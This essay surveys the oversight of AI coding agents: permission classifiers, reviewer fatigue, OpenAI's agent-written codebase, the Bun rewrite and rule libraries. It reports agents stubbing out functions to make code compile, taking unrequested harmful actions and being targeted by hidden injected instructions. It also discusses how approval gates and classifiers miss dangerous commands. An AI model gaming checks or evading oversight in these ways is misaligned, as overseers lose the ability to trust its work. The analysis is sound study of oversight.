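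The second stage produces this balance. On its own, the cautious first stage missed 6.6 per cent of the overreaching actions but stopped 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. If ten in 10,000 actions are harmful, adding the second stage lets through about 810 more harmless actions and roughly one more harmful one. That trade is worthwhile for an agent editing a website but not for one managing a hospital's records.

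The number of failures also grows with the fleet. Twelve agents that each take 60 actions an hour take 28,800 actions in a 40-hour week. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, about 29 are harmful and the classifier misses about five of them. With 120 agents, it misses about 49 a week, even though it is no less accurate.

### Whether the classifier is safer than a person

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the testers rejected 143 and approved the other 86 per cent. The testers would have been a weak second line of defence, because they caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have caught about 16 if the two had made mistakes independently, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for the testers to recognise.

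Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The figures also do not give the overall risk, which would require the total number of sessions in each mode.

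Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tested deliberate attacks by hiding malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded when the latest models ran without permission checks, so auto mode had almost no room to improve on that result.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This protection works even if no person or machine recognises a bad action in time, but it also limits what the agents can do.

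Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In March it conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checked every action carefully. The evidence suggests that few people check that carefully, and nobody overseeing a large fleet could.

Removing prompts also shifts work to the review of finished code. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, users produced about 25 per cent more pull requests. If reviews already took up 80 per cent of an engineer's time, 25 per cent more would take up all of it. The engineer gets back the time that prompts used to take, but only a careful engineer was spending much time on them.

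### How agents may weaken their own overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think the problem goes deeper than the number of prompts. They argue that current agents put people in a position where good oversight is barely possible, and that staying in that position makes people worse at it. (Passi also co-wrote the study of the Microsoft interviews, which the paper uses as evidence.)

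The argument starts with the developer's two jobs: getting the agent to finish a task and looking for reasons to stop it. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can absorb them. Most of its requests are routine, so people handle them quickly and by habit, and they find it hard to switch to careful thought when an unusual one appears. Over time they also lose practice in the work they are supposed to judge.

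Training could make this problem worse, because developers often treat approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever comes with a confident summary, training on their approvals will encourage agents to write confident summaries, which make users even less likely to check carefully. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a risk, not an observed effect. It is plausible because approvals can reflect fatigue and time pressure as much as satisfaction.

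Their remedies include changes to software and working conditions. A program could ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or ask them at an important moment what evidence would change their mind. It could also group related actions for joint review and handle simple checks itself. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have them do some of the work without AI, and drop output targets. They could also avoid asking people to approve work that benefits them. Separating approval from personal benefit would be a large change for software teams, where the engineer who approves an agent's actions is usually the one waiting for the result.

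Like the Australian framework, Mitchell and colleagues recommend testing reviewers with planted errors and timing their approvals. They acknowledge that this amounts to workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data. Users may also dislike software that slows them down. The paper draws most of its remedies from research on other kinds of technology and does not test the full set on people who supervise agents.

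One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise throughout a long plan. The February figures give the objection some support, since experienced users do change how they supervise, but they don't show whether those users have adapted well or merely stopped checking.

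### Reserving approval for irreversible actions

Others are less pessimistic and argue that approval gates fail because people meet too many of them. They think a gate can still work if it is rare and guards an irreversible action. Turan's simulation supports this view, since reviewers who tire catch more when they see fewer requests. Developers also seem to want such gates. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent wanted agents to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. Mitchell and colleagues include such gates among their own remedies, so the disagreement is mainly about how much else people need.

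In February, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions on its public platform appeared irreversible. The engineer's twelve agents take 720 actions an hour, so at that rate, prompting only for irreversible actions would produce about six prompts an hour instead of 240. Two minutes per prompt is a reasonable amount of time to understand a command, but the prompts would then take nearly 12 minutes of each hour, which is all the time that reviews of finished work left free in the first section's example.

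Irreversibility is an imperfect guide to danger. Anthropic's estimate, which an AI model made from individual actions, used an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action, but such an email is often harmless. A mistaken change that takes a payment system offline for an hour may be easy to reverse and still cost a lot of money. A useful gate also has to take into account how much damage an action could do.

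Even when prompts are rare, people may not read them carefully. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command even early in the session. If only one irreversible request in 100 is wrong, an engineer who sees 46 in an eight-hour day will meet a bad one about every two days, which is long enough to get used to approving them.

A permission prompt's content may matter as much as its frequency. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends telling users whether they could recover from an action. In the survey, developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files, though they may have been more careful to begin with. A reviewer can judge "Delete 14,000 customer records, with no backup" more easily than a line of code with the same effect.

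Some permission prompts become unnecessary if the action can be made reversible. If a system keeps deleted files for 30 days, the agent can delete files without stopping to ask, because the engineer has a month to notice a mistake. An email to every customer cannot be unsent, so someone still needs to read it before it goes out.

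## OpenAI's software product with no hand-written code

One team at OpenAI lets coding agents merge changes into its product without anyone's approval, and a person tests the application before each release. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes how the team got there. (The "harness" is the set of tools, documents and checks around an agent.)

In August 2025 the engineers started with an empty repository and a rule that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would write every line, including the tests and documentation. Five months later the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users inside the company. Three engineers, later seven, had directed agents that produced roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, though no comparable team tried it.

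### How checking became the bottleneck

A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is an average of about 670 lines per pull request. The team merged an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, so each engineer was responsible for about 2,300 new lines a day. Reviewing them would take nearly eight hours at 300 lines an hour, a plausible pace for careful reading. The real review load was probably higher, because the final count leaves out code that agents wrote and later replaced.

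Someone also had to run the application to check whether each change worked. Lopopolo says this human testing became the bottleneck as the agents' output grew.

The team responded by giving agents the tools a human tester would use. Each agent can start its own copy of the application, click through it, take screenshots, and search its logs and performance data. If an engineer asks for the application to start in under 800 milliseconds, the agent can measure whether it does. By February, an agent could also reproduce a reported bug, record a video of it, fix it, and record a second video of the fixed version. Some runs lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

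Checking a short video takes much less time than reproducing a fault. But the agent chooses what to record, so the video may show the repair working in one case and leave out another case that the repair broke.

The team also made human review before merging optional. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Suppose a review takes 15 minutes and one change in 20 has a fault that the review would catch. The team would then spend five hours on review to prevent one fault. That time is well worth spending if the fault would have leaked customers' files, but not if a colleague would have reported it and an agent could have fixed it within the hour. Lopopolo concedes that so few checks would be irresponsible in a team that produced less.

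### A short instruction file

Coding agents start each session with no memory of the project, so developers write instruction files, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's software loads automatically. The OpenAI team first tried putting all its instructions in one large file.

Lopopolo gives several reasons why this failed. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the long file crowded out the task and the code. The file presented so many rules as important that agents could not tell which ones mattered for the task. Rules went out of date and nobody removed them. The team also could not easily check such a long block of text automatically.

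The replacement is about 100 lines long and works like a table of contents for a folder of documents on subjects such as design, reliability, security and current plans. An agent opens the ones it needs. Automatic checks look for missing links and outdated documents, and a scheduled agent searches for passages that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

An agent can't use a decision that exists only in a chat thread or an engineer's head, so the team writes these decisions into the folder. In a later interview, Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo gives the example of an alert caused by a network request with no time limit. Lopopolo asks Codex to add the limit and to change the reliability document to require one on every network request.

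### Layers and linters

Documents alone did not keep the code consistent, so the team turned some of its rules into automated checks. It divided each part of the product into six layers, from basic data types to the user interface. Dependencies between layers may run in only one direction, which limits how far the effects of a change can spread. Code accesses shared functions such as login through a single interface.

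A linter, a program that scans code for forbidden patterns, enforces these rules. Lopopolo notes that companies usually postpone such strict structure until they have hundreds of engineers. This team of seven had about 500 separate packages of code. Lopopolo justified this by estimating that each engineer, with agents, was equivalent to 10 to 50 people.

Other linters enforce naming rules, limits on file size and a standard format for logs. The team writes the linters' error messages as repair instructions, so an agent can correct the code without asking anyone. An ordinary linter might report only "forbidden import, line 12" and leave the programmer to work out the fix.

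Some rules are hard to check with a linter. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that turns instruction files into automatic checks, and it separates rules that ordinary software can verify from those that depend on what the code is for. For example, ordinary software can check whether a file in one folder uses code from another, but it can't easily detect that a function is doing a job that belongs to a different part of the program. ContextCov gives questions of the second kind to a language model, which can warn of a possible violation.

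### Golden principles and scheduled clean-up

Agents copy patterns they find in the code, including bad ones, so one clumsy shortcut can end up in dozens of places. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly change the same program, reports that agents also tend to add new logic to existing functions instead of spreading it across separate ones, so complicated functions become more complicated.

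The OpenAI team used to spend every Friday cleaning up such code by hand. This became unworkable as the amount of code grew.

The engineers then wrote down firm rules, which they call golden principles, for keeping the code consistent. For example, agents must use shared functions instead of writing their own versions, and must not guess at the structure of incoming data. Scheduled agents search for violations, grade each part of the product and open small pull requests with fixes. Lopopolo says a person can review most of these in under a minute.

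Reviewing 40 such pull requests a week would take about 40 minutes, compared with a full day for every engineer under the old system. But a minute is only long enough to see whether a change looks reasonable, and even a small cleanup can introduce a subtle bug.

### Agents reviewing agents

Agents also do almost all the reviewing. The agent that wrote a change checks its own work, asks other agents to review it, responds to their comments and repeats the process until they have no more objections.

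At first, some exchanges between the writing and reviewing agents did not reach a conclusion because the writing agent acted on every comment. Lopopolo told Latent Space that the team changed the instructions for both. Reviewing agents now favour merging and omit minor points, and the writing agent may reject or defer comments.

These instructions keep work moving, but they make it easier for a real fault to get through. Lopopolo gives no figures for how many faults the reviewing agents catch or miss. The writing agent and the reviewing agents all run on Codex, so they may make the same mistakes.

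### How a review comment becomes a rule

Suppose an engineer comments on a new checkout page, "Use the shared price function here, because yen prices have no decimals." The comment corrects only that page, so the engineer then has an agent add the rule to the page design document, where other agents can find it and reviewing agents can check new pages against it.

Three weeks later, another agent writes code for invoice emails. It doesn't open the document about page design, and it makes the same mistake with yen prices. When documentation doesn't prevent a mistake, Lopopolo's team moves the rule into code. An agent writes a linter rule that forbids formatting prices outside the shared function, with the message "Call formatPrice instead, which handles currencies without decimals." The rule applies to every change, whether or not the agent has read the document. A scheduled clean-up finds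 the same problem in 14 older places in the code and opens pull requests to correct them.

If seven engineers each merge five changes a day, the team merges 175 a week. If one in 50 would contain this mistake without the rule, and each mistake takes ten minutes to notice and explain, the rule saves the engineers 35 minutes a week. If the rule takes an hour to write and test, it saves that much time in less than two weeks.

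But the rule leaves out part of what the engineer knew. A month later, an agent builds a spreadsheet export that needs plain numbers. The linter blocks them, so the agent inserts formatted prices, which the spreadsheet can't add up. The engineer would have spotted the exception. One of the Latent Space interviewers raised this problem with permanent rules, and Lopopolo replied that agents may push back. That helps with a reviewer's comment, but a linter rule blocks the change until someone rewrites the rule.

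### The port of Bun

The OpenAI team wrote its standards as it went along, but a project can also start with an existing set of tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using agents to translate all 535,000 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun, which Jarred Sumner created, runs JavaScript programs and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Sumner chose Rust because its compiler would catch many of Bun's recurring memory faults before the program could run. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025.

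Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux, the tests make nearly 1.4 million checks. They are a form of codified expertise because each one records somebody's decision about what Bun should do in a particular case.

Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the resulting guide on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. Two reviewing agents checked each change without seeing the writing agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. The compiler then found about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through. Once the program ran, they moved on to the failing tests.

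Sumner monitored the process and corrected the agents' instructions instead of repairing code by hand. At one point, agents replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins to make the code compile. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

After 11 days, every test passed on all six platforms. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and merged the new version. Model use cost about $165,000, and Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers a year. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites by hand often overrun because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one has to copy. A nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years, a problem that an 11-day rewrite largely avoids.

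Sumner read a lot of the new code, but could not have read all of it. The change added about a million lines, which would take one person 84 working weeks to read at 300 lines an hour.

### What Bun's tests could and could not establish

The Rust version passed its tests but still had faults in cases they did not cover. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one. The team has since fixed all of them.

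One bug came from a command inside a debugging check. Zig ran the command in every version of the program, but Rust removed it from the version that users receive, so live page updates failed in some projects even though debug versions worked normally. Another bug came from a placeholder that an agent had left in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded that limit, but only a test with an exceptionally large project would have caught the bug.

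The tests also missed older faults. By July, the Rust version had fixed 128 bugs that were still present in the last Zig version, even though both versions were developed with the same test suite. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review. It also began fuzzing, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find ones that break it. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests, which people review.

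Real use gave more evidence. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison found signs of it in his own installation. Prisma, a database company, used the new version to repeat a test in which the old version's memory use had passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds. The new version peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds. Bun (2026) included the port in a numbered release in August, three months after the merge.

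Translating an existing program suits this method unusually well, because the old version shows what the new one should do. For a new product, somebody has to decide what behavior the tests should check for.

### Whether instruction files help agents

More than 60,000 public software projects have instruction files for AI agents, but experiments have found little evidence that the files help agents complete tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects, using the developers' own instruction file, an AI-generated one or none.

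The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 per cent compared with no file, and the generated files lowered it by 2 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Generated files raised costs by an average of 23 per cent, and developers' files raised them by up to 19 per cent.

The agents did follow the instructions. For example, they used uv, a software tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it did not. But overviews of the project did not help the agents find the relevant files sooner.

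Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also tried documents that agents open when they need them, an arrangement similar to OpenAI's. Agents passed all the hidden tests in the following shares of runs:

| Instructions available | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full file loaded every time | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Documents opened on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

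These differences were not statistically significant either. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Khatri also examined runs that narrowly failed and found that the agents had made design or programming mistakes that more information about the project would not have prevented.

Instruction files may save time. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that the median run was 29 per cent shorter with a file, but it did not measure correctness. In Khatri's experiment, Claude Code ran the full set of tests less often when an instruction file warned that the full set took more than 20 minutes.

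None of this refutes Lopopolo's account, because the experiments tested whether agents could complete single tasks, while OpenAI's documents are also meant to keep a large codebase consistent over thousands of tasks. An instruction to use the shared price function may be useful even if it never changes a test result.

Studies of real projects give a better idea of which instructions work. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) examined 6,541 commits by agents in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* Agents complied more often than not, but compliance differed sharply between instructions, with some followed consistently and others never. The researchers could turn most of the instructions with visible effects into automatic checks.

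Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, compared instruction files with the code in 3,346 projects. They estimate that only 2.2 per cent of statements about where to find files and folders were wrong. But 33 of 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others conflicted with the existing code on the day they were written, and nearly all of those conflicts remained. An agent in such a project reads instructions that contradict the code. These findings support OpenAI's choice to use the instruction file mainly as a map and enforce important rules with linters, which would have reported the 33 conflicts the first time they ran.

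### Doubts about the experiment

In *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, Böckeler (2026) notes that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code. Böckeler's main criticism is that the team's measures protect the code's internal quality, but Lopopolo's account doesn't describe any verification that the product behaves as it should.

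This is slightly too harsh, because the agents do run the application, measure its performance and record their repairs. But an agent that has misunderstood a request can record a convincing video of the wrong feature working, and Lopopolo publishes no error rates.

Böckeler also doubts that the method would be worth the effort for older codebases, where new linters might produce an overwhelming number of warnings. Lopopolo warns that other teams should not expect the same results without a similar investment in structure and tools. That investment was substantial even in an empty repository. Lopopolo told Latent Space that for the first month and a half, working through agents was ten times slower than writing the code by hand.

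The biggest gap in the evidence is about maintenance. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody knows how well a codebase written entirely by agents will hold together over years. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), which proposes a study of this question, also describes the long-term effects as insufficiently understood.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tested how well AI models could build on earlier changes by people or by agents. Agent-written code lowered the models' success rate more often than human-written code did, though the effect varied with the model and type of task. The experiment covered only two changes in a row, so it can't show whether the problem gets worse over hundreds.

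*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that agent-written files changed less often than human-written ones. The agent-written files may need fewer repairs, or developers may avoid them because they are hard to understand. Agents did only about 17 per cent of the maintenance on files they had created. The OpenAI team has agents do all the maintenance on its product, so experience from ordinary projects may be a poor guide to how that product will age.

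### What the team has reported since February

In the Latent Space interview, Lopopolo said a stronger model raised output in January from about 3.5 merged changes per engineer per day to between 5 and 10. Switching between so many agents was exhausting, so the team built Symphony, a program that assigns tasks to agents and supervises them.

With Symphony, an engineer who reviews a change only has to accept or reject it. If the engineer rejects it, Symphony deletes the change and an agent starts again from scratch. The engineer is supposed to find and fix the cause of the problem first, for example by adding a missing instruction. This saves the time of correcting the change line by line, but the engineer still has to recognise a bad change quickly.

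Most human review now happens after the merge. Lopopolo reads a sample of changes to see where agents are struggling, and compares this to leading an organisation of 500 people. Based on the sampling figures in the first section, this should reveal common problems but miss most rare ones. The test before each release is another chance to catch those. Such testing is practical for a desktop application, but would be much harder for a website that changes many times a day.

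The engineers have also lost some of their knowledge of the product. Lopopolo has often lost track of the state of the code, and did not know that someone had replaced a tool the agents used for testing. The team meets for 45 minutes every day to share what has changed, which for seven people takes more than five hours of staff time a day. Engineers still closely guide the agents on entirely new products and the most difficult reorganisations of existing code.

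By June, output had reached 70 merged changes a week, according to The AI Native Dev's *Ryan Lopopolo* (2026), a podcast. This is presumably per engineer, since seven people at January's rate would already merge at least 175. According to the podcast's description, a new engineer made the team faster within two weeks. New engineers often slow a team down at first because colleagues have to explain how the project works. If new engineers now learn much of this from the documents and linters, those tools save experienced engineers time with new colleagues as well as with agents.

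## Rejection records, review templates and rubrics

When OpenAI's engineers reject a change, they can often turn the reason into a linter rule. A credit officer at a bank usually can't, because ordinary software can't check whether a loan memo makes sense. If the officer explains the problem only in an email or chat, an agent can make the same mistake the next week.

Nate B. Jones, who publishes a newsletter and podcast about AI, proposed in March 2026 that organisations keep and reuse experts' explanations for rejecting AI work. In *Stop accepting AI output that "looks right"*, Jones (2026) argues that an expert who rejects a piece of AI work and says why has created a new constraint, which can improve every later draft even if the rejected one is thrown away.

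### From a refusal to a record

Jones divides the skill into three steps. Recognition is noticing that something is wrong, and it comes from long experience. A loan officer who has reviewed 2,000 deals, for example, can sense when one is off. Articulation is explaining the fault precisely enough for someone else to act on it. Encoding is storing the explanation where people and agents will see it next time.

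Most organisations fail at encoding (recording what they reject), according to a study guide to Jones's video, *Stop Accepting AI Output That "Looks Right"*. Few people will open a separate spreadsheet to log a rejection, so Jones built a database that AI tools can use during a conversation.

A lending case shows what a stored refusal might contain. Suppose an agent drafts a memo on a company loan with two covenants, which are promises the borrower makes to the bank. Under one, the company must keep its total debt below four times its annual earnings, and the bank tests this at the end of every quarter. The other limits new borrowing, so the bank has to test it whenever the company wants to borrow. The agent treats the covenants alike and schedules both tests for the end of the quarter. A loan officer spots the problem and writes this record:

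| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Draft credit memo for a parcel company, section on monitoring |
| Fault | Both covenants have quarterly tests |
| Reason | The limit on new borrowing applies on the day the company borrows, so the bank could discover a breach nearly three months late |
| Rule | For each covenant, state what triggers the test and cite the clause in the loan agreement |
| Scope | Memos on company loans with financial covenants |
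| Exceptions | Some covenants apply at the end of a quarter only if the company has drawn heavily on its credit line; state both conditions |
| Test cases | An agreement with one covenant of each kind: reject a memo that gives both the same trigger. An agreement with two quarterly covenants: accept a memo that gives both the same trigger |
| Owner | Head of loan monitoring |
| Review date | In six months, or when the bank changes its standard agreement |

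The rule is the hardest entry to write. "Test the parcel company's borrowing limit when it borrows" is correct but too specific to help with the next loan, and "check covenants carefully" is too general to guide the agent. The second test case guards against overcorrection, because a reviewer who remembers only the original fault might reject any memo in which two triggers match.

As at OpenAI, a written rule may not be enough. *Make Bad Output Mechanically Hard*, a short guide for programmers, recommends the lowest-effort form of enforcement that works, which may be only a template, and a way to bypass it if legitimate exceptions are common. The bank could add a required "trigger" field to its memo form.

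### Evidence for storing corrections

Jones supports the proposal with argument and examples, not a trial. The main examples are Epic Systems, which makes software for medical records, and Bloomberg, which sells financial data. Both spent decades building their customers' working knowledge into their products. But both are expensive for customers to leave, so it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from that knowledge.

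The argument also relies on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that compares AI work with that of experienced professionals. In *Your prompts are disposable. Your rejections compound*, Jones says AI matches professionals on 70 to 83 per cent of well-specified tasks and describes the remaining 17 to 30 per cent as "where AI gets it wrong". That reads too much into the comparison, because a model can lose to a professional with a usable document or win with one that contains a serious fault.

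*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test. It collected 142 cases from real coding sessions in which an agent's behaviour went against a user's correction. It also tested six models, with various forms of help, on 19 new tasks where the same kinds of preference applied but were left out of the instructions.

| What the agent received | Preferences it followed |
|---|---|
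| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by a memory tool | 42.5% |
| Written rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 written rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with a defined scope, plus checks during the work | 70.1% |

In these results, written rules worked better than a memory of past corrections, which supports Jones's distinction between articulating and merely storing. But agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it, and checks during the work added about 16 percentage points.

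Zhou and colleagues used this finding to build a tool called TellOnce, which prepares its checks much as the bank's record does. It generates examples that obey the rule, examples that break it and examples to which it doesn't apply, and activates the check only if a separate model call labels them all correctly. In a test with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol violated preferences in 39 per cent of cases with the tool and in every case without memory, while its task scores hardly changed. However, the researchers were testing their own tool, and the first experiment had only 29 checks.

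*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a team that added a rule after each new kind of error and saw no repeats in 11 recorded sessions. Reviewers reported spending less time on mechanical problems and more on design. The study had no comparison group, and 11 sessions is a short run. An error that had previously appeared in one session in ten would have a 31 per cent chance of not appearing in 11 sessions, even if the rule did nothing.

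Neither study measures whether the hours saved on repeated faults exceed the hours spent writing and maintaining records.

### Checklists in operating theatres

Organisations can also codify expertise for human reviewers in a template that has the same questions for every item. The best-known evidence on templates comes from surgery, where the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist. Surgical teams use it, for example, to confirm the patient's identity and to count the instruments before the patient leaves the operating room.

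*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared about 3,700 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with about 3,950 treated afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and the complication rate from 11 to 7 per cent.

Ontario then got nearly all its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied more than 200,000 operations at 101 of those hospitals. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant.

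The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. That range rules out a halving but still allows for a worthwhile benefit. Ontario's hospitals also started with much lower death rates. Neither study assigned hospitals at random, so other changes at the eight hospitals could explain part of the improvement there.

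How teams used the checklist probably matters too. The eight hospitals had volunteered, and local teams trained the staff and observed operations. Ontario hospitals had to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they reported using one almost every time. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that ticking the boxes does not prevent complications unless people carry out the actions behind them. Even in the 2009 study, teams completed all six tracked safety steps for only 57 per cent of patients, up from 34 per cent before the checklist.

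This suggests that templates for reviewing agents' work should ask for evidence instead of a tick. A reviewer can answer "Covenants checked?" in one second without opening the loan agreement, but giving the clause number and trigger for each covenant takes several minutes and is much harder to do without reading it. A manager who tracks only the number of completed templates won't see the difference.

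### How many rules a model can follow

A library of rejections grows quickly. If the loan officer rejects ten drafts a week and a third of those rejections produce a new rule, the library reaches 80 rules in 24 weeks.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested how well models follow that many rules at once. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check, such as words to include or avoid and an exact closing sentence. The table shows the share of essays that obeyed every rule.

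| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Part of this fall occurs because every extra rule is another chance to make a mistake. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably at 40 rules as at 10, about 77 per cent of its essays would have followed every rule (the 10-rule rate of 0.94, before rounding, raised to the fourth power). The actual figure was 24 per cent, so the model also became less reliable on individual rules.

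Fitting more required words into a short essay is harder for anyone, so losing track of the words may not fully explain the models' errors. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) removes that difficulty by using meaningless text and rules that each replace one word with another. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, could follow about 37 rules while still making 95 per cent of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when the replacements were packed as densely as possible.

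Results from ordinary work are less alarming. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites an experiment with 1,650 coding sessions in which the length of the instruction file had no significant effect on compliance. Most rules in such a file don't apply to the current task, whereas all of Eliav's rules applied to every essay. Compliance probably depends on how many rules apply to one piece of work, and the scope field in the bank's record helps to limit that number.

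A model can also follow rules less often when its task is demanding. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), compliance with formatting rules dropped by 2 to 21 per cent when the model had to solve a problem at the same time. A prominent reminder restored compliance to 90 to 100 per cent, but became unreliable when several rules applied together.

Agents may follow rules drawn from rejections less reliably than most other rules. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 models on coding rules and found that they followed rules that went against their default behavior about 6 percentage points less often than rules in general. Every rejection record starts with something an agent did by default, so a rejection library would consist largely of such rules.

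### AI reviewers with a rubric

Agents break some of the rules they receive, so an organisation might have another model grade their work against a rubric, a template with scoring criteria. That model can pass far too much work. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. An AI reviewer judged that 65.7 per cent of the answers followed all ten, but a program that checked the same answers found that only 21.3 per cent did. So at least two-thirds of the answers the reviewer passed must have broken an instruction.

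An AI reviewer does better when it has to point to specific faults. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested one on a collection of personal documents with 47 known out-of-date statements. In a single run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of them, and at least 93 per cent of the problems it reported were real. A person can therefore act with some confidence on the problems such a reviewer reports, but a report of no problems is weak evidence that there are none.

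Judging overall quality is harder than finding stale facts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

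Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60 per cent of the time. Almost all the others performed at about chance level, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest on general tests of agents. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, so the order of the models means little, but all of them scored well below the experts.

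An AI reviewer can make mistakes even when it has a rubric. Baig and colleagues gave the models the researchers' own rubric, which told them not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations still relied on how well they answered it 42 per cent of the time. Swapping the order of two proposals also shifted some models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points.

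Examples of past expert judgements helped some models but not others. Models often used them to infer a particular researcher's favourite techniques instead of learning what makes a proposal good. An AI reviewer given a bank's records of rejected loans might likewise learn that one loan officer dislikes lending to restaurants.

The experts were not very consistent either, agreeing with one another only 53 per cent of the time before discussion and without filtering for confidence. After discussion, and counting only strongly confident judgements, agreement rose to 68 per cent, partly because some disagreements had come from misreading a proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *TASTE* objected that about ten minutes per proposal was too little to form a considered opinion, which seems right, but busy experts often spend less than that on an agent's work. A hurried refusal may reflect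 a personal preference or a misreading, so a second expert should review it before it becomes a rule for everyone.

AI judgement looks much better in *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), where models designed a series of AI experiments, saw the results and decided what to try next, while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the experimental computing, at about one-thirtieth of the cost. The models learned from each result, and Sherburn scored them on what they achieved, not on whether experts agreed with their choices. Models may judge well when they soon see the results of their choices and badly when expert opinion is the only guide. A loan officer's decisions are closer to those in TASTE, because a bad loan can take years to fail. Alternatively, the expert preferences in TASTE may be too noisy for anyone to predict well.

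### What experts cannot write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a face, for example, without being able to describe how they do it. This tacit knowledge makes it hard to get from Jones's first step to the second.

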